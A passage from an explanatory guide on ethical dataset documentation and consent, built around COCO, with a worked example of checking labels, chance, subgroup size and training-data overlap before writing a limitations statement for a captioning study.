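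Andrews and colleagues point out that authors usually write such documents after collecting the data, and can fit the account to the data they have. They recommend publishing a purpose statement before collection, setting out why the data are needed, who may use them and for what. They also recommend informed consent from everyone identifiable, an easy way to withdraw it and, for children, both a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement. COCO's users can't apply most of this advice retrospectively, but they can write down the purpose of their own study before they look at the results.

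Ciston's (2025) field guide advises people who work with existing datasets to check the licence, look for problems with consent, find out whether the makers have withdrawn the dataset and see how others have used it. Ciston argues that ignoring a dataset's ethical problems is itself a choice, and that researchers should be willing to pause or stop a project.

These documents work only if people read and act on them, and researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after their makers withdrew them. Conferences can add some pressure. As of 2023, according to Andrews and colleagues, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML asked authors to consider the ethical and social effects of their finished work. NeurIPS also required authors to follow established rules on human subjects, but only if they interacted with people directly, so the requirement would not cover most studies of COCO.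 Computer vision conferences had not yet introduced ethics review. In a guide first published in 2023, Ciston wrote that careful dataset practices were becoming a condition of acceptance at top conferences and journals. Requirements change from year to year, so authors should check the current instructions on licences, consent and withdrawn data before they start.

### A limitations statement for a small study

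Suppose a student wants to know whether a captioning model mentions fewer absent objects when prompted to list the objects in a picture before describing it. The student tests an ordinary prompt and the new one on 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set. According to COCO's labels, the captions mention an absent object in 60 images with the ordinary prompt and 45 with the new one.

Before reporting this as a 25% reduction, the student should make a few checks:

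- **Labels.** COCO's annotators missed some objects, so the student looks at all 105 apparent mistakes without knowing which prompt produced each caption. In 20 of the 60 images and 15 of the 45, the object is there. The true totals are 40 and 30.
- **Chance.** The new prompt removed the mistake from 22 images and introduced one in 12 others. A split this uneven would occur fairly often even if the prompts were equally good.
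- **Groups.** About 14 of 500 random images would show a darker-skinned person prominently, and about three a darker-skinned woman. That is too few to compare groups.
- **Training data.** The student checks whether the model's developers used COCO, because a model may do better on images it has already trained on.
- **People shown.** The student confirms that COCO has not been withdrawn, and avoids printing recognisable people or publishing captions that describe them.

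The paper could then include this statement:

> We tested 500 COCO photographs. Most of COCO's photographs come from North America and Europe, so the results may not hold elsewhere. According to COCO's labels, the new prompt reduced captions with invented objects from 60 to 45. We checked every case and found 35 objects that were in the photographs but not labelled, so the correct figures are 40 and 30, a difference that could be due to chance. We had too few images of darker-skinned people to tell whether the prompt works equally well for them. The model's developers do not say whether they trained it on COCO. The people in the photographs did not consent to this study, so we publish only totals.

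Readers of the longer statement learn that a third of the apparent mistakes were faults in the labels and that the remaining improvement is uncertain. They can also see that comparing groups would require a different sample, perhaps one with all of the roughly 1,100 validation images that show darker-skinned people prominently. If the paper said only that COCO may contain biases that could affect the results, readers would have no reason to doubt the 25% reduction in particular, because the same is true of every study that uses COCO.
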